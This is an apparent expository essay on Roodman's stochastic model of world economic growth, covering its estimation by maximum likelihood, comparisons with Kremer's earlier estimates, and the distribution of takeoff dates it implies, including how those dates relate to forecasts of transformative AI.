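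Steady growth hardly ever occurs in such a system. In the one-variable equation it requires B to be exactly 0, and the larger model requires a similar coincidence among its coefficients. Yet steady growth is the central result of the standard model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s. They obtained it by leaving technology and labour outside the feedback loop. Suppose that capital has an exponent of 0.3 and labour 0.7, and that technology and labour each grow by 1% a year for reasons the model does not explain. Growth is steady when capital and output grow at the same rate, g:

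g = 1% + 0.3·g + 0.7 × 1%

The solution is a growth rate g of about 2.4% a year. If technology and labour are assumed not to grow, g is zero too. Constant growth is therefore an assumption of the Solow model, not a result.

Solow had good reason to assume steady growth, since growth in industrial countries had been fairly steady and he did not claim to know what drove technology. He also distrusted models that reach infinity in a finite time, joking that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another to do so "before Christmas". But a model that assumes steady growth cannot be evidence that growth will stay steady. Jones has suggested that population growth is the underlying source of the steadiness. Roodman replies that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the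 same pace.

### What a scale effect of 0.55 implies about research

Near an explosion, a model with four changing inputs becomes simple enough for a single B to summarise. All the inputs receive part of the same output, so if one goes to infinity, the others do so on the same date. Depreciation becomes negligible compared with reinvestment, and the level of output is then enough to determine the growth rate.

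To calculate B, let T be the time left, and leave out natural resources so that the exponents on capital, population and human capital sum to 1. On a hyperbolic curve, every growth rate is proportional to 1/T.

1. Capital, population and human capital grow in proportion to output divided by their own level. Since output is technology times these inputs, that ratio is proportional to A. Technology must therefore be proportional to 1/T.
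2. Technology grows in proportion to Y/A^θ, where θ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but with research now measured in spending instead of people. This rate must also be proportional to 1/T, so Y is proportional to A^θ/T, which is 1/T^(1+θ).
3. The growth rate, 1/T, is therefore proportional to Y^(1/(1+θ)).

So B = 1/(1+θ). In the example where doubling every input quadruples output, a unit of research spending always adds the same amount to technology, so θ is 1 and B is 0.5.

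Roodman's estimate of B for gross world product, 0.55, implies that θ is about 0.8. Each doubling of technology then raises the research spending needed for another 1% advance by about 75%. Using a slightly different approximation, Roodman estimates the returns to research, which equal 1 − θ, at 0.20 with a standard error of 0.18. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If returns were zero, a dollar of research would add the same amount to technology at any level of technology. His other versions of the data give values of B between 0.43 and 0.63 and returns between −0.31 and 0.47.

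These figures are less informative than their standard errors suggest. The formula describes an economy close to explosive growth, but most of the observations used in the estimate come from millennia when output grew by a small fraction of a percent a year. The formula also assumes that output drives population growth, which is no longer true in rich countries.

### Acceleration when ideas are getting harder to find

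In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with the progress it produced in several fields. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, they found that research productivity halves every 13 years, a result Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. At that pace, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep technology growing at a constant rate.

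Such findings can be consistent with accelerating growth. In Roodman's example, technology doubles in the first generation and research becomes half as productive, so each further 1% advance takes twice as much spending. But output quadruples, and research spending with it, so technology grows twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues attribute steady growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling research productivity. Growth accelerates if effort rises by more than is needed to offset that fall.

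Whether the model explodes, and how soon, depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Roodman recalculates Bloom and colleagues' figures for American research since 1930 to fit his own model and gets a θ of about 4, which means that each doubling of technology would make another 1% advance take 16 times as much research. With natural resources fixed, his model explodes whenever θ is below 10, so it still explodes at 4, but much later. A θ of 4 implies a B of about 0.13, which at 3% growth puts the explosion around 250 years away instead of 61.

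Even this result requires population to keep rising with output. If population does not depend on output, the feedback runs only through technology, capital and human capital, and Roodman's condition for instability holds only if θ is below about 2.6. The value of 1.5 he chose for his simulations is low enough, but with the value of 4, growth would settle at a steady rate. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore compatible with the long acceleration of the past, when more output meant more people. It is a much stronger objection to a future explosion, unless something other than population growth supplies the extra research.

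The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a related objection to forecasts in which AI replaces human labour. Once machines do all the work, the economy can produce more of every input, and explosive growth follows trivially if those inputs together have increasing returns. Diminishing returns to research could prevent that condition from holding. The criticism is fair in that the assumed exponents largely determine the result, but this is also true of models of steady growth, which require that these returns not be increasing.

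### What the theory leaves out

Output cannot become infinite, so these models must omit something important. Roodman cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted similar curves and regarded such infinities as signs of an approaching change of regime. He identifies three omissions that might matter.

The equations leave out delay by treating innovation as a continuous stream of tiny improvements that reach the whole world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and any fixed delay keeps output finite. In the example with generations, output goes from 1 to 4, 36, 1,764 and about 3.3 million, but stays finite in every generation. Each later figure is roughly the square of the one before, so the logarithm of output about doubles each time, as in Lee's double exponentials. Roodman concludes that delays rule out infinite output but not stupendous growth. Delays could still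 postpone a takeoff considerably, because at 30% growth output doubles in less than three years, which is faster than many inventions have spread.

The fixed investment shares are another weakness. People in the model put 25% of output into capital and 2.5% into research, whatever these investments yield. Real investors respond to returns and try to anticipate them. They might put far more into research as it became more profitable, or people might choose to consume more and invest less. Fixed shares do little harm in a model that settles into steady growth, because conditions hardly change, but they are much harder to defend when the model's economy grows a thousandfold.

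Physical limits are the third omission. Production needs usable energy, and the sun and the earth's interior supply a limited flow of it. Economists such as Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly have long complained that standard production functions ignore this. Roodman's model does include natural resources, but gives them an exponent of 0.1, which makes them easy to replace. Losing 90% of them would reduce output by only about a fifth. Holding them constant slows the explosion but does not prevent it.

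He therefore ran another simulation in which economic activity uses up resources. It starts with plentiful resources and the same values as the version that exploded in about 1800. Resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year, as sunlight replenishes the living world, while production depletes them in proportion to output. At first output is so small that resources accumulate, which brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Then output surges, depletion outpaces renewal, and the stock of resources plunges, bringing output down to zero.

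Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, so the simulation doesn't estimate when a collapse would happen or how likely it is. It does show that accelerating-growth models need not end in infinity, as critics complain, since this one accelerates and then collapses. The collapse is so complete partly because the investment shares stay fixed. People in the model keep depleting resources at the same rate per unit of output until nothing is left, whereas real people might conserve them or find substitutes.

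## Adding random shocks and estimating the parameters

The growth equation gives a smooth path, but plagues, wars and bursts of invention kept pushing the real economy off it. To estimate the scale effect (B) from historical data, a researcher has to decide how these shocks enter the equation. Kremer and Roodman made different decisions, and their estimates of B for world population differ by a factor of about two.

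### Regressing growth on population

Kremer used 37 growth rates, each the average yearly growth of world population between one date and the next, from 1 million BCE to 1990. He first fitted a straight line relating growth to population. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and the line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as his simplest model predicts. If population had no effect on growth, the slope would have been close to zero.

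A straight line assumes that B is 1. To estimate B instead, Kremer fitted

growth rate = constant + K·P^B

where P is population at the start of the interval. He used nonlinear least squares, minimising the squared gaps between actual and fitted growth rates.

The intervals range from ten years to 700,000. Average growth over a long interval is less erratic, because good and bad years partly cancel, so in one version he gave long intervals more weight. The estimates of B are as follows, with standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) in brackets:

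| Last interval begins in | Weighted by length | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.43 (0.12) |
| 1960 | 1.22 (0.11) | 0.91 (0.10) |

The 1.22 estimate comes from the sample that excludes the 1970s and 1980s, when falling birth rates may already have been slowing population growth. Excluding those decades raises the weighted estimate but lowers the unweighted one by more than a third. A change that large is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 0.1. Kremer warned that a range of exponents fit almost equally well and that the estimates "should be taken with a grain of salt".

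He also pointed out that independent errors in the population figures make a scale effect harder to find. If the figure for one date is too low, measured growth from that date to the next is too high, so low populations seem to go with fast growth.

### Why early shocks matter later

Kremer's regression has one random error for each interval. Roodman objects that this ignores how a shock affects later growth. When an economy's growth depends on its size, a shock to its size also changes how fast it grows from then on.

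For example, suppose that B is 1 and population is growing at 1% a year, which puts the explosion date 100 years away. A single shock then raises or lowers population by 25%, and no others follow:

| Shock | Population just afterwards | Growth rate | Years left | Population after 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 80 | 20 |
| None | 1 | 1% | 100 | 4 |
| −25% | 0.75 | 0.75% | 133 | 1.7 |

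The two shocks are the same size, but after 75 years the first has multiplied population by five and the second has roughly halved it. Over a long interval, even symmetric shocks therefore produce a range of possible outcomes with a long upper tail. Nonlinear least squares leaves this out because it calculates the growth that the starting population implies, then adds an error unrelated to events inside the interval.

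The method is also inconsistent when intervals differ in length. Suppose Kremer's equation holds over five years. Applying it twice gives growth over ten years, but the second step starts from a population that the first shock has already changed. The first shock now appears inside the term P^B as well as being added on, so a regression that is right for five-year intervals is wrong for ten-year ones. Equal intervals would not solve the problem, because shocks would still compound within each.

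Kremer's results show how much the length of the intervals can matter. For the period after 200 BCE, the slope of his straight line is 0.54 when he uses every date and 1.11 when he keeps only dates about 200 years apart. Kremer explains that growth speeds up during an interval, so average growth over two centuries exceeds what the starting population alone would imply. He acknowledges in footnotes that a shock in one period affects growth in the next, and that an explicitly random model would bring further complications.

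### Growth with continuous shocks

Roodman found a solution in stochastic calculus, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century to bring randomness into calculus and which economists use to price financial options. A diffusion model describes how a quantity changes over an infinitely short time, with a predictable drift and a random shock. Growth over a decade or a millennium is the accumulation of these tiny changes, so a single equation covers intervals of every length. His equation is

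dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP, and dY is its change over the short time dt. The first term, sY^(1+B), is the earlier growth equation, in which higher output leads to faster growth. The second, δY, adds a constant percentage rate of growth or decline. A negative δ represents depreciation.

Only the last term is random. W is a Wiener process, a random walk that moves continuously. Its change over t years averages zero and has a variance of t, so the standard deviation is 1 over one year and 10 over a century. Changes in separate periods are independent.

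The factor in front of dW sets the size of the shocks. Divided by Y, it gives random growth over a year a standard deviation of about σY^(B/2), or a variance of about σ²Y^B. The feedback term divided by Y is sY^B, so the variance of random growth is a fixed multiple of the growth that comes from feedback. As the economy grows, its growth rate therefore rises and becomes more volatile. Roodman chose this form for the mathematics it makes possible, not because the historical record suggested it.

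The equation produces a different history each time it runs from the same starting point. In Roodman's example, the wheel is invented a thousand years early in one history and never in another. Actual history is one draw from these possible histories.

### A change of variable

The equation is hard to solve in this form, but replacing Y with X = Y^(−B) makes it much simpler. When B is positive, X falls as GWP rises, and infinite GWP corresponds to X = 0.

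Without shocks or depreciation, X is the expression in brackets in the solution of the growth equation, y₀^(−B) − s·B·t. X falls by s·B every year, and Y goes to infinity when X reaches zero.

Shocks add two things. The random term becomes proportional to √X. There is also a small upward push, because X is a curved function of Y, and a fall in Y raises X slightly more than an equal rise lowers it. Shocks that average zero for Y therefore raise X on average. For a smooth path this effect disappears as the time steps shrink, but a Wiener process is so jagged that it remains. Itô's rule gives its size as σ²B(B+1)/2 per year. The full equation is then

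dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2.

The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951. In 1985 the economists John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross applied it in finance, where it is a standard model of interest rates. They required b to be negative and c positive, which draws the rate back towards a positive average. In Roodman's fit to GWP, c is negative, and X drifts down to zero instead.

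The transformation has two advantages. First, it gives an exact formula for the probability distribution of X at any later date, given its value now. For most equations of this kind, researchers must approximate the distribution by simulating many paths for every set of parameters they try. Second, the link to Feller's process guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution once the modeller has specified what happens at zero. The usual theorems do not guarantee this, because they assume that the drift never steepens beyond some limit, and accelerating growth violates that assumption.

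### What happens at infinity

The random part of the equation fades as X approaches zero, so X cannot jump to a negative value. The modeller still has to specify what happens if X reaches zero. With an absorbing boundary, X stays at zero, which means a permanent explosion in GWP. With a reflecting boundary, X immediately rises again and GWP returns from infinity, so the probability of a permanent explosion is zero.

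The value of c limits the choice of boundary. When X is zero, bX and the random term vanish, so only c can move X. If c is negative, nothing can lift X off the boundary, and only absorption makes sense. If c is greater than a, it pushes X up strongly enough that X never reaches zero from above. Both kinds of boundary are plausible only when c lies between 0 and a.

Roodman estimated the model with each kind of boundary and kept the absorbing one, which fit better. In his preferred estimates, c is about −23 times a, far from the range in which both kinds of boundary would be plausible. He had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. Because of depreciation, a small enough economy does tend to shrink instead, but the estimated threshold is only $69 million, compared with GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE.

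If B were negative, X would rise and fall with Y, so the boundary at zero would instead represent zero output. Absorption would mean that civilization collapsed permanently, and reflection would mean that it recovered. The equation can represent accelerating, steady or slowing growth, depending on B, and the data determine which fits best.

### Maximum likelihood

Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means he chose the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. A fair coin would do this 12% of the time, and a coin with a 70% chance of heads would do it 27% of the time. No other chance of heads makes this result more probable, so 70% is the maximum likelihood estimate.

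For GWP, the method scores each observation given the one before it. GWP was $397 billion in 1700 and $741 billion in 1820. Starting from the 1700 figure, Roodman's preferred parameters imply a distribution for 1820 centred on about $640 billion, with roughly two thirds of outcomes between $480 billion and $920 billion. The score is the height of this distribution at the actual value, $741 billion. Different parameters would move the distribution or change its width, and so change the score.

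Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring dates and multiplying the scores gives the likelihood of the whole series. In practice, Roodman adds the logarithms of the scores, each multiplied by the weight that reflects how uncertain the figure is. A computer then adjusts the four parameters until the total is as high as possible. The series has 36 dates, but there is no earlier date from which to predict the first, which leaves 35 observations.

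The formula for the distribution includes the length of each gap between dates. The first two dates are 5,000 years apart and the last two are only nine years apart. The model handles both consistently because the same continuous process generates the change over each gap.

### Comparing the two methods on simulated histories

Roodman tested both estimators on artificial data for which he knew the right answer. He generated histories from the diffusion model with B set at 0.552, starting from GWP of $1.6 billion and moving forward a tenth of a year at a time. Each ran until GWP reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He then recorded GWP at 36 dates with the same relative spacing as the real data, so a history that took half as long had observations twice as close together. Finally, he applied nonlinear least squares and maximum likelihood to each history:

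| | Nonlinear least squares | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimates of B | 0.136 | 0.05 |
| Average error in B | +0.019 | −0.0008 |
| Share of histories in which the method found an answer | 98.8% | 97.1% |

The number of histories is unclear. The paper's main text gives 10,000, but a footnote mentions 1,222, of which Roodman kept 1,000. Either number is enough to establish the difference in precision. An estimate's scatter usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so least squares would need about seven times as many observations to match maximum likelihood's precision.

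This test favours maximum likelihood, as Roodman acknowledges. The diffusion model generated the data, and maximum likelihood is in theory the most efficient method when its model is correct. The test measures the gain in precision if world history followed this equation, but provides no evidence that it did. The simulated figures also contain no measurement error, and Roodman discarded histories in which GWP ended lower than it started, because both methods tend to fail on them.

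### The preferred estimates

With GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, Roodman's preferred series gives these estimates:

| Parameter | Role | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Scale effect | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| s | Pace of growth from feedback | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.58 × 10⁻⁴ |
| δ | Constant growth or decline | −0.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ |
| σ | Size of the shocks | 4.57 × 10⁻³ | 0.92 × 10⁻³ |

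The scale effect is more than eleven standard errors above zero. Depreciation is too small to distinguish from zero. Putting these values into the equation gives the growth that the model implies at different points in history:

| Year | GWP | Average growth per year | Standard deviation of one year's shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 billion | 0.016% | 0.5% |
| 1 CE | $78 billion | 0.16% | 1.5% |
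| 1700 | $397 billion | 0.40% | 2.4% |
| 1950 | $5.3 trillion | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | $73.6 trillion | 7.1% | 10% |

In 10,000 BCE, a typical year's shock is about thirty times as large as that year's average growth. But average growth accumulates in proportion to time, while the total effect of the shocks typically grows only with the square root of time, so average growth dominates over several thousand years.

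The parameters also explain the median explosion date of 2047. In 2019, X was about 0.00207 and was falling by an average of 0.000072 a year. At that rate, it would reach zero in a little under 29 years. Shocks move the median slightly earlier, to about 28 years.

The standard error of 0.049 assumes that the equation and Roodman's choice of data are right. Other choices can change B by more than that. Including every annual figure since 1950 lowers B to 0.43. In Roodman's tests for systematic error in the early figures, B fell to 0.49 when he shifted the series down and rose to 0.62 when he shifted it up.

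The gap between Roodman's and Kremer's results is larger still. When Roodman fitted the diffusion model to world population, he got a B of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.07, about half of Kremer's 1.03 and less than half of his 1.22. Both took most of their early figures from the same atlas. The change of method probably explains only part of the gap, since in the simulations least squares overestimated B by just 0.02 on average, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14. Roodman's series also starts much later and runs to 2019, so it includes the decades after 1968, when population growth fell by half from its peak of 2.1% a year. Halving B doubles the wait for an explosion, so the choice of sample and method matters a great deal.

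### Testing for exponential growth

Roodman tested whether exponential growth could explain the data by fitting a restricted version of the model, with s set to zero, and comparing its likelihood with that of the full model. Setting s to zero removes the feedback and leaves only the constant rate δ and random shocks. GWP then grows exponentially on average, and any acceleration in the record must be due to chance.

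The test statistic is twice the difference between the log likelihoods of the full model and the exponential model. If exponential growth were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. It is 61.72, so the weighted data are about 25 trillion times as likely under the full model as under exponential growth. For world population the statistic is 41.64, so the test firmly rejects exponential growth there too.

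This is strong evidence against a constant average growth rate over the past twelve thousand years, but much weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth, because the test compares only these two possibilities. A model with a low growth rate before the Industrial Revolution and a higher one after it would also fit far better than a single rate, without implying any further acceleration.

### The costs of a solvable model

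Reducing the world economy to one variable leaves out the relationship between population and income. The Malthusian explanation for millennia of nearly flat incomes needs at least two variables. Roodman notes that a model with only GWP may therefore fail to reproduce both the long period of near-stagnation and the takeoff of recent centuries.

Another drawback is the restriction on the shocks. Because B appears in both the drift and the random term, the effects of size on growth and on volatility cannot be estimated separately. Any other form of shock would break the link to Feller's process and its exact formulas. Roodman warns that this restriction could lead the model to misjudge how random economic history has been, and data from recent decades suggest that it does. The preferred parameters imply yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 5% in 1950, rising to 10% by 2019. In his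 data, annual growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Shocks as large as the model's would have pushed growth outside that range in many years.

The model also has no memory, in that the distribution of future GWP depends only on its current level, whether the economy reached it through a boom or decades of slow growth. The likelihood can therefore be calculated from the probability of each figure given only the one before. But conditions that speed up or slow down growth, such as political institutions or birth rates, can last for generations. Kremer's regressions gave some evidence of this persistence. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated, was 0.84 in his weighted straight-line regression on the full sample, so errors in neighbouring periods tended to be alike. Kremer suggested that a break in the pattern around 200 BCE might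 be responsible.

Roodman's model implies growth of 7.1% a year for 2019, but recent growth has been slower. Because the model assumes that shocks are independent, it can explain the shortfall only as a chance run of negative shocks, and its forecast from 2019 starts at 7.1%.

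## Turning a fitted model into a distribution of takeoff dates

Roodman's fitted model gives a range of possible explosion dates for two reasons. First, nobody knows what shocks the economy will face, so even a model with exactly the right coefficients can't give a single date. Second, the coefficients are estimates, and somewhat different values would fit the past almost as well. Better historical data would reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients but not about future shocks.

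### The spread from future shocks

As in the estimation, X is GWP raised to the power −B, and GWP becomes infinite when X reaches zero. Roodman derives an exact formula for the chance that X reaches zero by any date. If depreciation is small enough to ignore, the wait in years follows the same distribution as

wait = X₀ / (a·G)

X₀ is the starting value of X, and a measures the size of the shocks to X. G is a positive random number drawn from a gamma distribution with one parameter, its shape, which is also its average. In Roodman's preferred estimates, X drifts down by 22.78a each year, and the shape is 22.78 + 1 = 23.78. If the drift were stronger relative to the shocks, the shape would be larger and the waits would vary less in proportion to their length.

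The calculation for 2019 takes four steps:

1. GWP was $73,640 billion, so X₀ is 73,640^(−0.552), or about 0.00207.
2. Roodman estimates the logarithm of a at −12.66, so a is e^(−12.66), or about 0.00000318. Dividing X₀ by a gives 651.
3. Half of all draws of G fall below 23.45. The median wait is therefore 651/23.45, or 27.8 years, which puts the median explosion date at about 2047.
4. Only 5% of draws exceed 32.3, which gives a wait of 20 years, and only 5% fall below 16.4, which gives a wait of 40 years.

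With the coefficients fixed at their best estimates, 90% of explosion dates fall between about 2039 and 2059, and the chance of an explosion by 2040 is about 8%. Roodman publishes the formula, the coefficients and the median, but the range and the 8% are new calculations from them.

The distribution is slightly lopsided. Its range extends 12 years after the median but only 8 years before it, because a run of bad shocks also slows later growth.

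The width of this range depends on σ, the coefficient that sets the size of the shocks. The model's yearly shocks look too large compared with the growth record since 1950. Halving σ and keeping the other coefficients fixed would narrow the range to roughly 2041 to 2050. But the model also treats shocks as independent, and if spells of slow or fast growth tend to last for decades, the range would widen again.

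### Adding parameter uncertainty

Roodman simulates 10,000 futures from 2019, each with its own random shocks. To include uncertainty about the coefficients, he draws a new set for each future from a multivariate normal distribution centred on the best estimates, with its spread taken from the maximum likelihood fit. A forecaster who needs only explosion dates could skip the simulation by drawing a set of coefficients, then a value of G, and putting both into the formula.

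The coefficients have to be drawn jointly because their errors are correlated. A different B changes the scale on which X is measured, so a has to change with it. Combining a high B with an unrelated a would produce a model that fits history badly. If the errors were independent, the published standard errors would imply a standard error of about 19 years for the median explosion date. Roodman accounts for the correlations and gets 8 years.

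Roodman does not publish the full set of relationships, but his standard error is enough for an approximation. The table assumes that the median wait has a standard error of 8.1 years, that errors in it are symmetrical in percentage terms, and that they are independent of future shocks:

| Explosion by | Shocks only | Shocks and parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Below 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 2037 | 1% | 11% |
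| 2040 | 8% | 22% |
| 2050 | 70% | 62% |
| 2060 | 96% | 86% |
| 2100 | Above 99.9% | 99.9% |

The middle 90% of dates now runs from about 2034 to 2069. The median barely changes, but the chance of an explosion by 2040 nearly triples. The chance of an early date is especially sensitive to parameter uncertainty because shocks alone can produce an early explosion only through a long run of favorable ones, while a slightly higher scale effect brings the date forward without them.

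Roodman's own simulations give similar results. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, an online post about when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, uses ruler measurements of his chart to estimate about a 10% chance of near-infinite GWP by 2037 and 20% by 2040.

The standard error of 8 years measures how precisely the data locate the median explosion date, not how widely the possible dates are spread. In his less technical account, Roodman gives the median of 2047 a 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years, or 2031 to 2063. A manufacturer that tested a million light bulbs would know their median lifetime almost exactly, yet any one bulb might still fail much earlier or later. Similarly, if the coefficients were known perfectly, the standard error would be zero, but the explosion date would still range from about 2039 to 2059.

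As Roodman points out, the simulations leave out uncertainty about whether the equation itself is right. This matters most for the probability that no explosion ever happens. Depreciation can prevent an explosion, but only if the simple formula puts it more than about 54,000 years away, by which time depreciation would have overtaken growth. Roodman puts the chance of this, starting from 2019, at about 8 in 10⁷⁰.

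The 8 in 10⁷⁰ chance of no explosion and the 99.9% chance of an explosion by 2100 both assume that growth keeps following the equation. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that growth had permanently stopped following it should put the chance of no explosion at about 10%, because 8 in 10⁷⁰ adds almost nothing to that.

### How the choice of data moves the median

Roodman also fitted the model to different versions of the data. The last column shows how fast a smooth hyperbolic curve with the same scale effect and explosion date would be growing in the final year of the data. This is calculated from the rule that the time left before the explosion is 1/(B × growth rate), where B is the scale effect.

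| Data | Scale effect (B) | Median explosion date | Growth in the final year on a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GWP from 10,000 BCE** | | | |
| One figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.5% |
| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.3% |
| **GWP from 1 million BCE** | | | |
| One figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7.2% |
| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.7% |
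| **Preferred series with early figures changed** | | | |
| Early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 | 6.6% |
| Early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 | 6.8% |
| **Series that stop in 2000** | | | |
| Roodman's figures | 0.60 | 2031 | 5.4% |
| De Long's figures | 0.52 | 2022 | 8.8% |
| **Other quantities, from 10,000 BCE** | | | |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 1.1% |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 6.5% |
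| French GDP per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 2.3% |

Large errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the forecast takeoff date. In the test that lowers those figures, Roodman divides GWP in 10,000 BCE by 2.7. GWP grew about 46,000-fold between then and 2019, so on the logarithmic scale that matters for estimating B, this division increases the total rise by only about 9%. B falls by 11%. The recent figures stay almost the same, so the fitted growth rate in 2019 does too, and the wait until takeoff lengthens by about a tenth, or three years.

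Annual figures after 1950 have a much larger effect because they lower both quantities that determine the wait. They add more than 60 observations, nearly all with full weight, from a period when GWP rose enormously but its growth rate stopped rising. B falls by more than a fifth and the growth rate on the smooth curve by a third, so the wait from 2019 nearly doubles, from 28 years to 54.

Roodman notes that if the model were correct, using annual figures would not bias the forecast. The 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 is about three times the preferred estimate's standard error, which suggests that the equation does not match how yearly and long-run changes occurred. Roodman prefers one figure per decade because short-term booms and recessions probably bias B downwards. That is a reasonable argument about B, but the annual versions start from growth rates closer to the 3.7% that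 the world economy averaged between 2000 and 2019. For a forecast of the next few decades, there seems to be little reason to give 2047 much more weight than 2073.

De Long's series gives an earlier date despite its lower scale effect, probably because he added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. That addition makes the fitted growth rate at the end of the series much higher. Both projections start from GWP in 2000, so the relevant difference is the nine years between their dates, not the gap between either date and 2047.

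World population has nearly the same scale effect as GWP, but its median explosion date is 128 years later because its growth rate (final column) was only about 1% a year by 2019. Roodman attributes the late date to the worldwide fall in birth rates. The date is also imprecise, with a standard error of 48 years.

The results for output per person deserve little weight. Roodman's equation assumes that a quantity feeds its own growth through reinvestment, but people reinvest output, not output per person. The fits are also poor. The median path for GWP per person starts in 10,000 BCE and explodes before 6800 BCE. The three world forecasts are also inconsistent, since GWP is population multiplied by GWP per person. GWP per person is forecast to become infinite in 2028 and GWP in 2047, but if the first happened, GWP would have to become infinite in 2028 too.

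### Starting the model in the distant past

The same preferred coefficients give a very different forecast, with a median explosion date of 1527 CE, when the simulated history starts in 10,000 BCE with GWP at $1.6 billion. Roodman ran twenty such histories as an illustration, and one exploded by 3000 BCE while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Under the full formula, which includes depreciation, the middle 90% of explosion dates runs from about 1900 BCE to 7400 CE.

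This range covers more than nine thousand years, compared with twenty for a forecast from 2019. The gamma distribution has the same shape in both cases, so the proportional spread is similar, but the wait from 10,000 BCE is about 400 times as long. A forecast from 2019 can be much narrower because it starts from the known level of GWP, which already reflects twelve thousand years of shocks.

A history with no explosion by 2019 is quite ordinary under the model, even though the median explosion date is 1527. By the same calculation that gives this median, a little over 40% of histories that start in 10,000 BCE reach 2019 without exploding.

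The results for simulations starting a million years ago are harder to reconcile with history. When Roodman fits the model to all the data, including annual figures after 1950, the estimated chance that an economy starting in 1 million BCE never explodes is 98%. GWP at that date was about $50 million, below the estimated threshold of $77 million at which growth just offsets depreciation, so most simulated economies dwindle. Of 99 histories Roodman simulated, one took off, within a quarter of a million years, and the rest never escaped decline.

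Taken literally, this means that civilisation was very unlikely to arise. Roodman offers two explanations. The first is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. He cites the physicist Brandon Carter's anthropic principle, which says that observers should expect to find conditions that allow them to exist. Only a history in which the economy survived and grew could include someone who studies its growth. Given that such a person exists, a takeoff is likely in retrospect, even if it was unlikely a million years ago.

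This reply is correct that survival alone can't refute a model in which survival is rare, because nobody could have observed the alternative. But survivor selection doesn't explain why takeoff took so long, since a history that took off 250,000 years ago could also have had observers. In Roodman's series, GWP had reached $400 million by 300,000 BCE, well above the threshold. From there, the same coefficients give a median wait of about 29,000 years until takeoff, and a chance of less than one in a million that GWP would stay finite for the next 300,000 years, as it did.

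Roodman's other explanation, that the model is substantially incomplete, is therefore more convincing. The model lacks the Malthusian balance between population and income, which would have damped both upturns and downturns in the economy. It also uses the same coefficients before and after humans acquired language.

The 98% figure depends heavily on how often the late twentieth century is sampled, which should not matter this much to the estimated prospects of early humans. With one figure per decade after 1950, the estimated threshold falls to $45 million, just below the starting level, and the chance of no explosion drops to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points. These problems are a reason to give less weight to the explosion dates of 2041 and 2060, which come from the million-year series. They have little direct bearing on whether an economy the size of today's would decay,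 since GWP in 2019 was nearly a million times the threshold.

### How the date depends on the definition of takeoff

All of these dates are for infinite output, which cannot happen. On Roodman's fitted line, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times its level in 2019, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Nearly all the growth comes in the last few years, when the equation is least believable. Forecasters can avoid relying on those years by choosing an event that happens earlier on the curve. With a scale effect of 0.55 and an explosion date of 2047, a smooth curve gives these dates:

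| Event | Years before the explosion date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth reaches 10% a year | 18 | 2029 |
| GWP begins a doubling that takes four years | 13 | 2034 |
| Growth reaches 20% a year | 9 | 2038 |
| GWP reaches ten times its 2019 level | 8 | 2039 |
| Growth reaches 30% a year | 6 | 2041 |
| GWP becomes infinite | 0 | 2047 |

Roodman's model, which includes random shocks, gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. Davidson uses 30% as the threshold for explosive growth. The smooth curve gives a similar date, 2041.

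Forecasts about AI often use a lower threshold. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by roughly 20% to 30% a year. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* uses another version of her definition, which requires the world economy to more than double within four years. From Roodman's chart, the post estimates that GWP doubles between 2037 and 2040 on the median path, and so dates transformative AI to about 2037. That doubling takes only three years. A doubling in just under four years would begin in about 2034 or 2035, so the post's definition implies a date slightly earlier than 2037.

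The model can only estimate when growth will reach a given rate, so neither date is a forecast of when AI will arrive. Forecasters attribute that growth to AI because they can think of no other plausible cause, but the model contains no information about AI, and the post advises against using it to predict AI.

The takeoff date depends less on the choice of threshold than on the growth rate at which the curve starts. The smooth curve takes nine years to go from 20% growth to infinite output. Starting the curve at the economy's recent growth rate of 3.7% instead of 6.5% means it reaches 30% growth about twenty years later, in the early 2060s.

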